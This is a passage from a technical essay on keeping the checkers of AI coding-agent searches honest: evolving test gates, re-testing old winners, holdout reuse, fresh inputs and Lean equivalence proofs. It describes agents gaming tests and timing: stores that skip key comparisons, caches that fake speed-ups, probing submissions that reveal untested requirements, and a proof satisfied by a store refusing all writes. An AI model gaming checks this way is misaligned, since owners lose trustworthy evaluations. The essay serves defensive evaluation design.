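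In a search for speed, this formula can protect a hack that many candidates inherit, as can EvolveCoder's rule for dropping tests. Suppose five of eight stores share a hack and pass four of five tests, while the other three have no hack and pass all five. Each hacked store has a fitness of 5 × 4 = 20, and each of the others has 3 × 5 = 15. The test that exposes the hack scores 3 × 15 = 45, and every other test scores 5 × 20 + 3 × 15 = 145. The search would therefore favour the hack and discard the one test that exposes it, unless a reference solution or another outside check overruled these scores.

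### Re-testing the old champion

A new test has no effect on earlier candidates unless the checker runs it on them. Suppose candidate 12 is the array that never compares keys, which handles 3.1 million requests per second, and an audit after candidate 15 adds a test that would reject it. If candidate 12 is not re-tested, it stays at the top. Every correct store that follows is slower, so the run returns candidate 12 even though it would fail a test now in the test set.

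The earlier selection model shows how much this matters. As before, suppose that 2 per cent of accepted candidates are wrong and faster than any correct one. Suppose also that audits after candidates 15, 30 and 45 each block half of the remaining hacks. These figures are invented.

| Gate | Risk that the fastest of 50 is wrong |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 64% |
| Three audits, without re-testing old candidates | 42% |
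| Three audits, with re-testing | 12% |

Most of the benefit of auditing is lost if the new tests apply only to new candidates.

Re-testing everything takes time. If each audit adds three tests, the checker must run them on 15 stored candidates, then 30, then 45, which makes

3 × 15 + 3 × 30 + 3 × 45 = 270 test runs.

Re-testing only the five fastest programs takes 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 tests. At two minutes per test, that is an hour and a half instead of nine hours.

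The limit of five is risky, however, because the fastest stores may all descend from the same hack. If all five fail, the new leader is a candidate that has not been run on the new tests. Testing the stores in order, from the fastest down, until one passes everything is safer. Slower stores can wait, since they cannot take the lead unless that store fails a later test.

If the owner withdraws the power-cut test, the checker should return stores that failed only that test to the search. It may never have timed them, because it times only stores that pass the gate. It therefore needs to keep rejected stores so that it can time them later, and record which tests each one failed.

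### Changing the tests only at checkpoints

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) treats re-scoring more formally. Its system searches for better AI agents by having agents rewrite their own code. On coding tasks, a second agent reviews the first agent's patches, and the search improves both agents. The reviewer stays the same between checkpoints, so all scores from that period are comparable. At a checkpoint, a new reviewer can replace the old one if it does better on a fixed set of patches already known to have been accepted or rejected. The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It re-scores old candidates only when the search returns to them, using their stored outputs.

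In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues report that the new reviewer barely changed the ranking in a control run that kept the old scores. When they erased the scores, each new reviewer reordered the candidates, though one successful line of agents survived every change of reviewer.

Spacing the checkpoints further apart as the run goes on limits the number of extra evaluations. If each checkpoint comes after ρ times as many evaluations as the one before, re-scoring adds at most ρB/(ρ − 1) evaluations to a run of B. With ρ = 2 and a run of 50, the checkpoints come after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and re-scoring adds at most 63. Re-scoring everything after each of the first 49 evaluations would add 1,225.

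This schedule suits a changing reviewer better than an auditor that looks for hacks. In the example, nothing changes after evaluation 32, so a hack that appears at 33 would go uncaught until the end of the run. An auditor also needs the schedule less, because adding a test doesn't invalidate earlier test results and speeds the way replacing the reviewer invalidates all the old verdicts. The checker has to run only the new test.

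On DeepSWE, Iacob and colleagues' best coding agent passed 82.1 per cent of held-out tasks, against 75.0 per cent for a search with a fixed evaluator. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the reviewer, because the new system also gained feedback from having a reviewer at all. The percentages are consistent with a held-out set of 28 tasks, in which case the lead is two tasks.

Checkpoints make it easy to give each test set a version number and attach that number to every score. If version 2 adds the scrambled-key test, the owner can report that the array reached 3.1 million under version 1 and failed version 2. The record should also state why a test changed, because a program that fails a new test was not necessarily wrong from the start, as the array was. In *Multi-step SWE*, a benchmark by Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), an agent upgrades a program through successive releases,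 and the expected output changes only where the specification does. One task upgrades an interpreter for the language Lua, in which version 5.3 introduced a separate integer type that changed some numeric results, so an interpreter that gave the old results was correct before that release.

### How repeated feedback leaks a hidden test

A hidden test set becomes less reliable as an agent uses its scores, even if nobody changes the tests and the agent never sees them. The statistics are clearest for an exam of n random requests that estimates a program's true pass rate, meaning the share it would answer correctly over all requests of that kind. If someone chooses k programs before seeing any scores, a standard bound that Blum and Hardt (2015) use in *The Ladder* gives

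P(any estimate is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n).

With 500 programs and 10,000 requests, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that any estimate is off by more than 2.2 percentage points. Adding programs increases this margin only slightly, because it scales roughly as √(ln k / n) for k programs and n requests.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Reusable Holdout* that the usual statistical methods assume the analyst chose a procedure before looking at the data. In practice, analysts use earlier results to choose the next analysis, and a coding agent that reads its scores does the same. The bound above then no longer applies, and the worst-case error grows like √(k/n). Ignoring constants, the error for the same k = 500 programs and n = 10,000 requests is about 0.22 instead of 0.025.

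Blum and Hardt give an attack that produces this kind of error. Suppose the exam has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain key exists, and the agent knows none of the answers. It submits 500 sheets of random guesses. Nearly all score close to 50 per cent, and the best scores about 51.5. The agent keeps the sheets that scored at least 50 per cent and takes a majority vote among them on each question. On average these sheets are right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their small advantages. The combined sheet scores about 55 per cent on this exam but still only about 50 on any other.

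The constants make the gain smaller than 0.22, but the gain keeps growing. With 2,000 sheets, the vote would reach about 60 per cent, while the best single sheet would still score under 52 per cent.

Ordinary data analysis can have the same effect even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues generated random data in which no variable predicted the label. They looked for variables that seemed to predict it in both the training data and the 10,000 hidden examples, then combined the strongest 500. The combination was over 63 per cent accurate on the hidden examples but no better than chance on new data.

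Both groups propose revealing less about the test scores. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, shows a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The worst-case error then grows like the cube root of (ln k)/n, or about 0.085 in the example.

Dwork and colleagues count the possible sequences of answers the agent could receive. There are 2^k sequences of k pass-or-fail answers, and the agent might write a different next program after each sequence. If each of those programs has at most a chance β of getting a misleading exam result, the total risk is at most 2^k × β. Their SparseValidate method stops answering after a set number of failures. With 50 answers and at most three failures, there are 20,876 possible sequences instead of about 10^15. An owner could use this by giving the hidden exam only to candidates that are likely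 to pass.

These methods allow a test set to be reused more times, but not indefinitely. According to *The Generic Holdout*, n samples can support a number of queries exponential in n if the queries don't adapt to earlier answers. With ordinary adaptive reuse the number is only linear in n, and with Dwork and colleagues' method it is quadratic.

Real users may overfit less than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a prediction contest where 200 teams made 1,785 usable submissions and the public ranking used 3,600 hidden examples. They suggest that people who only check whether a new entry clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder. An agent that reads every score and has been told to raise it may not behave this way.

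### Requirements that the exam never samples

All these bounds compare the exam score with the true pass rate on the kind of requests the exam contains. If the exam draws keys only from 0 to 999, the array that never compares keys scores 100 per cent, which is also its true pass rate on such requests. The statistical error is zero, but the store still mixes up customers' data, and drawing a million more requests from the same range would not reveal the fault. The theory can help an owner judge how long a test set remains a fair sample, but not whether it contains the right kinds of requests.

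An estimate accurate to two percentage points also cannot distinguish a store with rare faults from a correct one. For example, the same-size write in Jitskit's Cachelib store damaged about one read in 225 million.

Repeated feedback can show the agent which requirements the exam doesn't test. The agent might submit a store that keeps only the last 32 bits of each key. If it passes, the exam probably contains no two keys that differ only in the other bits. Another submission could skip the wait for the disk, and another could stop checking the length of values. After ten such submissions, the agent knows which of ten requirements it can drop. Limiting how many results the agent receives slows this down, but each omission remains until a new test covers it.

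### Drawing fresh inputs for every evaluation

An owner can keep a test's rule fixed and change only its data, as the scrambled-key test does. If the new inputs are generated after the agent writes a candidate, the candidate cannot depend on them. When each of k candidates is tested on its own n random inputs, the error returns to √(ln k / n), even if the agent reads every score.

Eighteen of the 69 tasks in Multi-step SWE ask an agent to speed up functions in real libraries, one group at a time, without changing the results. The checker generates its inputs at grading time and uses different ones for correctness and speed, so a function can't save its answers during the correctness check and return them during the speed test.

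This did not stop every form of caching. While attacking their own checker, Zeng and colleagues wrote a cache for the cryptographic library BoringSSL that returned stored outputs for repeated inputs. The cache made one encryption function appear 194 times as fast, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The checker now changes the input on every timed call. Later steps also re-test the functions from earlier steps, so an agent can't break them to speed up new work.

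Fresh inputs make comparisons less fair, because one candidate may get easier inputs than another. The transaction-scheduling evaluator generates a new workload each time, so Oved and colleagues had to re-evaluate the best program from every run. In a search for faster code, the checker can run the current best program and the new candidate on the same fresh inputs. If it also records the random seed, anyone can repeat the comparison.

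Random tests also give a faulty program another chance each time the agent submits it. If a fresh draw exposes the fault 90 per cent of the time, the program passes one attempt in ten and has a 90 per cent chance of passing at least once in 22 attempts. To prevent this, the checker can save any input that exposes a fault and add it to the gate permanently.

### A final exam that nobody reuses

An owner can let the gate evolve and still keep one fixed measurement by setting aside an exam before the run. Neither the coding agent nor the auditor sees the exam or its results, and the owner runs it once, on the winner. Iacob and colleagues similarly use one part of their data to inform the agents' edits, a second to decide which agents and reviewers to keep, and the third only after the search is over. SpecBench's gap between visible and held-out scores is also this kind of measurement.

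If the winning program fails the hidden tests and the agent learns why before trying again, passing the same tests the second time is much weaker evidence that the code is correct. The owner can add the old hidden tests to those used during the run and write a new hidden set. Dwork and colleagues note that before their work, collecting a fresh hidden set each time was the only approach known to be safe.

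The held-out tests used for final evaluation should come from a different source than the tests candidates must pass during the run, such as recorded production traffic or a tester who has not read the tests used during the run. If the same person writes both sets, both are likely to omit the same requirements.

A long run also involves many decisions about which program to keep, and each one can be wrong. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. Its method limits the total risk of a wrong decision by limiting the sum of the risks at each step. If 50 decisions share a total risk of 5 per cent equally, each can carry a risk of only 0.1 per cent. The method also requires new reference data each time a new agent is adopted, because the test depends on which tasks the current agent fails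 and which it handles, and both can change with the new agent.

### Bespoke OLAP's separate phases

*Bespoke OLAP* (Wehrstein, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes analytical databases, which summarise large tables, for a known dataset and set of queries. Unlike Jitskit, it keeps correctness and performance optimisation "strictly separated". The agent first plans how to store the data and writes a simple version of each query. It starts to optimise only once the results match those of DuckDB, an established database.

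The separation is not complete, because the system keeps checking correctness while the agent optimises. It compares results with DuckDB's for various query parameters, runs random tests continuously, and can return to an earlier version if a change breaks something. The rule for deciding whether an answer is right stays fixed. Using a single thread, the finished engines ran the full set of queries 11 times as fast as DuckDB on one standard benchmark and 45 times as fast on another.

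Fixed rules suit this problem well. DuckDB can supply the right answer for any query parameters, so the checker doesn't need an auditor to work out expected results. The engines also keep their data in memory and answer a fixed set of queries, so crash recovery and conflicting writes matter much less. A general-purpose database can answer any query outside that set.

The case for changing the tests during the run is stronger for the key-value stores that Liu and colleagues synthesise. These stores have to recover from crashes and handle overlapping writes, and there is no equivalent of DuckDB for those behaviours.

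Wehrstein and colleagues can also respond to a new requirement by regenerating the whole engine, which takes minutes to hours and a few dollars. When runs are that quick and inexpensive, the owner can keep the tests fixed during each run and repair them between runs. Joint evolution is more useful when runs are slow or expensive, or when the next hack is hard to predict. Even then, it is worth keeping a slow but validated store from the start, so that the owner still has something to deploy after a new test is added.

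### The cost of a growing test suite

Every test added to the gate runs on all later candidates, and the agent has to read the failures. *Small but Mighty* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents TeSearch, a method for finding test suites that are both small and effective. TeSearch prompts a language model for suites of different sizes and keeps the best at each size. Once it has found a good suite, it increasingly favours smaller ones. The researchers measured a suite's quality by multiplying the share of code lines its tests run by the share of mutants they catch.

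Across three language models, the final suites averaged 29 to 39 tests. Without the preference for small suites, they averaged 59 to 85, and quality fell slightly. Larger suites were therefore no better, at least when a model could choose all the tests together.

They then used the small suites to check 470 rewrites of an AI agent's own code. The suites rejected 59.9 per cent of the rewrites that changed the code's behaviour, whereas the project's existing tests rejected 25.3 per cent. The suites took 3.5 seconds on average to reach a decision, compared with 5.9 seconds for the existing tests. They also rejected ten of the 253 harmless rewrites (4.0 per cent), while the existing tests rejected none. GPT-5.4 wrote all the rewrites, and the program was a few hundred lines long, so the rates may differ for a large storage system.

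This method can't be applied directly to an evolving gate, because the gate's tests arrive one at a time in response to hacks. But the owner can remove redundant tests between audits. A test is redundant if other tests reject every stored program that it rejects. For instance, if test 1 catches hacks A and B, test 2 catches only B and test 3 catches C, the owner can drop test 2.

The comparison should use the whole archive of rejected programs, not just recent candidates, because old hacks can return when old tests disappear. Slow tests, such as one with a billion operations, can stay in the gate if the checker runs them only on candidates that would become the new best.

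### Which design suits which use?

The table gives a reasonable starting point for three common uses.

| | Benchmark | Training environment | Production build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Compare agents fairly | Reward the right behaviour across many tasks | Deploy one fast, correct program |
| When tests change | Between published versions | At checkpoints, with a frozen gate in between | After each audit, once the new tests have passed their own checks |
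| Test inputs | Hidden, and the same fresh draw for all entries where possible | Fresh for every attempt | Fresh, plus every input that has exposed a fault |
| Old results after a change | Re-score, and publish both versions | Discard rewards that depended on the old tests | Re-test from the fastest down until one passes everything |
| Final exam | Hidden tests with few answers and little detail | Separate tasks that never provide reward | Tests from another source, used once |
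| Main remaining risk | A known gap stays open until the next version | The model learns a hack between checkpoints | A faulty test rules out the fastest correct design |

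## Can a proof of equivalence replace a growing test suite?

A test suite checks a program on some inputs, however many tests an auditor adds. A proof can cover every input. In *agentic verified optimisation*, as Ye and colleagues call it, an agent receives a working function f and must return a faster function f′, along with a proof that both give the same result on every input. The agent's task is to

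minimise t_B(f′) subject to f′ = f,

where t_B is the running time on a chosen workload B. The original function serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one. The programs and proofs are in Lean 4, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof, decides whether the constraint holds.

If the kernel accepts only correct programs, then q, the share of fast wrong programs in the earlier selection model, is zero, and the owner can try as many candidates as the budget allows.

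A proof of equivalence can replace tests only if the agent cannot cheat the proof check. The agent might change the original function, assume the result as an axiom, or prove one program correct and have the computer run another. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues copy each submission into a fresh version of the project with the original function unchanged. They allow only Lean's three standard axioms and reject any code that would make the computer run a different program from the proved one. The same rules apply to every function, whereas an auditor has to write new tests for each kind of program.

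### From exponential recursion to a table

One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list. This is the most numbers one can keep, in their original order, so that each is larger than the one before it. For the list 2, 5, 3, 4, the answer is 3, because the longest such subsequence is 2, 3, 4.

The original function goes through the list and remembers p, the last number it kept. At each number x it tries skipping x and, if x is larger than p, also tries keeping it. It then returns the better result. On an increasing list of n numbers this creates 2^n branches, or more than a billion for 30 numbers.

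The agent's version works backwards and records the longest increasing subsequence that starts at each number:

| Number | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest subsequence starting here | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each entry is 1 plus the largest entry to its right that belongs to a larger number. Filling the table takes about n² steps. On the 261 timing inputs, the total time fell from 1.42 seconds to 0.32 milliseconds, a speed-up of about 4,468 times.

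The proof has to show that the two versions agree on every list. The usual method is induction, which shows that they agree on the empty list and that they still agree after someone adds a number x to the front of a list on which they agreed. But once the original function keeps x, it processes the rest of the list with p = x, and the assumption covers only the case where it has kept nothing yet. The agent therefore proved a stronger statement:

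for every list L and every p, query(table(L), p) = helper(L, p).

Here `helper` is the original recursion, and `query` finds the largest table entry whose number is greater than p. Both give 0 for the empty list. If x is larger than p, adding x to the front of L gives

helper: max(1 + helper(L, x), helper(L, p))
query: max(1 + query(table(L), x), query(table(L), p)).

The assumption for L makes the corresponding terms equal. If x is not larger than p, both versions skip it. The original task is the case where p is empty.

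A failed proof gives the agent less information than a failed test. The program may be wrong, or the agent may not have found the right intermediate statement. Unlike the verifier in counterexample-guided synthesis, Lean doesn't supply an input on which the program fails. An agent with a limited budget may therefore give up on a fast and correct program, which is a false rejection. It makes sense to run quick tests first and attempt a proof only for candidates that pass.

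### Fast paths with a guard

The guarded program described earlier runs a specialised function g when a property P holds and the original f otherwise, so the agent only has to prove that g(x) = f(x) whenever P holds.

If checking P takes time c and P holds on a share a of the calls, the average time per call is

c + a × t_g + (1 − a) × t_f,

where t_g and t_f are the average times of g on the inputs where P holds and of f on the rest. The guard is worthwhile if c is less than the time it saves. In one application, the agent made a function for powers of ten return immediately when the exponent is zero. This made it 9.29 times as fast on a benchmark that included zero exponents, and the proof covers all the other exponents too.

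A proof also makes it safer to show the agent the workload, because the agent can then use what it learns only to change which inputs run fast.

A proved speed-up can still be useless to the owner. The store that kept a seed for each key and regenerated the benchmark's values could be changed to check on each put whether the value matches the generator's output, keeping the seed if it does and the full value if it doesn't. This store would return the right data to every client, so the agent could prove it correct. It would still be very fast on the benchmark, but with real data the check would only slow it down. Even with a proof, the owner needs realistic values for the timing runs.

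### Results on functions and applications

Ye and colleagues tried the method on 189 short functions from Verina, a benchmark of Lean programs. They also had agents translate existing C, C++, Go and Rust programs into Lean, and optimised functions in 17 of the translated applications. The table uses the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n speed-ups. A value below 1 means the optimised program is slower.

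| Comparison | Faster | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 189 Verina functions, against the originals | 156 | 1.851 | 1.117 |
| 92 rewritten functions, against the Lean translations | 92 | 1.864 | 1.402 |
| 51 application scenarios, against the Lean translations | 47 | 1.120 | 1.077 |
| The same 51 scenarios, against the original programs | 3 | 0.148 | 0.160 |

On Verina, a few very large gains pull the mean well above the median. The three largest, up to 128,292 times, came from replacing a sum computed term by term with a formula. Of the 156 improved functions, 85 gained 25 per cent or less. Some of the smallest gains may be noise, since any ratio above 1 counts as faster. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier project that timed pairs of identical programs and found an average "speed-up" of 1.12. To reduce this noise, they ran nine paired trials in alternating order.

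The gains for whole applications were smaller because most of each application's code did not change. If the rewritten functions take up a share a of the running time and become s times as fast, the application's speed-up is

1 / (1 − a + a/s).

If the rewritten functions ran 1.864 times as fast and the whole application ran 1.12 times as fast, those functions took about 23 per cent of the original running time. Even if they took no time at all, the application would be only 1.3 times as fast. The estimate is rough because the averages combine very different programs. The agent also chose functions by reading the code, and it could not change input or output. Ye and colleagues suggest measuring where an application spends its time before choosing what to rewrite, and rewriting whole modules.

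The last row of the table matters most to owners of existing C or Rust programs. On average, the optimised Lean applications ran at about 15 per cent of the original programs' speed, so few owners would want to deploy them. The experiment shows that agents can prove useful rewrites, but it does not yet show that this is a practical way to speed up existing software. One proposal is to translate two versions of a Rust function into Lean, prove the translations equal, and keep running the Rust code.

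### What equality leaves out

A proof of equality is useful only if the owner trusts the original, because the faster version will reproduce any errors in it. For the applications, the proofs apply to the Lean translations, and only tests connect those to the original programs. If a translation mishandles a rare option, a rewrite proved equal to it will do the same. Across 40 translated programs, the translations passed 87.68 per cent of the hidden tests that the originals passed, and for the file archiver 7zip they passed 62.74 per cent.

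The tests that guided the translations had gaps too. When the researchers planted 190 faults in the original programs, the agents' tests caught 101. These tests examine only a program's external behaviour, so they may have missed some of the other faults because those had little visible effect.

Ye and colleagues exclude input, output and calls to code outside Lean, because Lean has no definition of what those operations do. A proof about a key-value store that writes to disk would first require a mathematical model of the disk.

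Requiring exact equality can be too strict for floating-point arithmetic. At the usual 64-bit precision, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1, so a program that adds numbers in a different order fails the constraint even if its owner would accept the rounding. The owner can ask for a proof that the results are close instead, but a loose definition of "close" can let wrong programs pass, like the test tolerance that accepted an all-zero softmax output.

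The proof also does not cover running time or memory. The owner still has to measure both, and the measurement can be unfair, as it was when Linux had merged the memory pages of one store but not the other.

### A concurrent store written from scratch

A new store has no earlier version to serve as f. For one client, the simple list of puts could serve as f if we treat a store as a function from a sequence of requests to a sequence of replies. But when clients' requests overlap, several sets of replies can be right, so the proof has to establish *refinement*, which means that the specification allows everything the store can do.

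Agarwal and colleagues used refinement for data stores that keep copies of the data on several machines. They gave their agents seven formal specifications written by people, including one that requires clients to always see their own latest write. The agents produced a proved store for each specification, on average taking 6.8 hours and costing $106. With the same instructions and budget, Codex and Claude Code each succeeded reliably on two. Experts had needed 9 to 12 months to write a proof for an earlier store of this kind.

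Part of this success depended on an audit. In one run without it, an agent wrote a store that never accepted a write. The proof was still valid, because a store that applies no writes cannot apply them in the wrong order. Without the audit, only 7 of 21 runs produced a store that would have passed it, compared with 20 of 21 for the full system.

The same approach might have exposed the same-size write in Jitskit's Cachelib store. To prove that readers never get a damaged value, the agent would have to show that an unchanged version word means nobody has written to the value in the meantime. A same-size write makes this false, so the proof would fail however rarely the error occurred. A proof for the repaired store would also have to assume that positions in the log never repeat, which holds only until a thread has written a terabyte. The agent would have to state that limit, and the owner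 could then decide whether to accept it.

Agarwal and colleagues' proofs do not go into this much detail. In their model, a machine applies each write in a single step, so a half-written value can't occur. Their specifications also omit fault recovery and adding machines while the store is running. A proof about Jitskit's stores would have to model the separate steps in which threads copy bytes, as well as crashes and the disk.

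### Testing a verified compiler

Even a fully proved program depends on software and hardware whose behaviour the proof assumes. Ye and colleagues, for example, trust Lean's compiler to translate their proved functions into correct machine code. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) tested one such layer, a compiler called Axon that a coding agent wrote under human supervision. Proofs cover Axon's main translation steps.

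| Kind of code | Example in Axon | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The main translation steps, and the program that checks certificates | The certificate checker may reject a valid optimisation |
| Checked | Optimisations, each of which must supply a certificate that it preserved the program's meaning | A faulty optimisation loses speed, because the compiler discards it |
| Unverified | The code that reads programs and prints instructions, and the model of the processor | The compiled program may give wrong results |
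| Specification | The definition of what a source program means | The definition may not match what people intended |

Rinard's system tested the processor model and the instruction printer by running random sequences of instructions both in the model and on a real processor, then comparing the results. In the first half hour, 82 per cent of the 8,200 sequences exposed a defect. In one case, the model compared floating-point numbers as if they were whole numbers, which reversed the order of negative numbers. A compiler can be correct according to that model and still produce a program that takes the wrong branch on a real processor.

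The reading code failed on all 13.77 million programs that Axon's printer had written, because the two used different formats for the first line. These failure rates reflect how often a few defects came up in random tests, so they don't show how often Axon would fail on ordinary programs. An agent fixed five defects in the model and instruction printer and four in the reading code and its matching printer, and the next round of tests found no defects.

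Tests of the optimisations led to 14 more repairs. One fixed an optimisation that could overwrite a value the program still needed. The checker had rejected its certificate, so the error never reached a compiled program. Eight of the repairs made the checker accept valid optimisations that it had been rejecting. The proof that the checker is sound had not ruled out these rejections, because soundness only means that the checker accepts no incorrect optimisations. The agent also updated the proof for each of these eight repairs.

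Axon compiles a small language, so a larger compiler may have different weaknesses. But the same method would suit a key-value store that has been proved correct. If the proof assumes that data survive a power cut once the disk confirms a write, the owner should test that assumption by cutting the power on real machines.

### How much auditing would remain?

The nine hacks that Liu and colleagues catalogued give a rough idea of which parts of the auditor's work a proof could take over.

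| Hacks | Number | Would a proof rule them out? |
|---|---|---|
| The short hash, the direct-indexed array, the bitmap and the regenerated values | 4 | Yes, a proof of equality with the list of puts would be enough |
| The cross-thread write and the same-size write | 2 | Yes, but only with a model of how threads share memory |
| The unequal value limits, the warm-up effect and the memory pages never released | 3 | No |

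A proof could therefore replace the tests for four of the nine hacks with a fairly simple model, and for six with a much harder one. The nine cases come from only four runs, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also exclude Jitskit's surviving defects, such as long pauses during checkpoints, which a proof would address only if the specification covered them.

The auditor would spend less time looking for inputs that break a candidate and more time examining the specification, the model of the machine and the timing runs. It would also have to look for proofs like the one for the store that refuses every write. To reduce the number of proofs needed, the owner could run the existing tests on every candidate and require a proof only for a candidate that would become the new best. A fault that the proof rules out would then need a permanent test only if the test saves time by rejecting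 bad candidates early.
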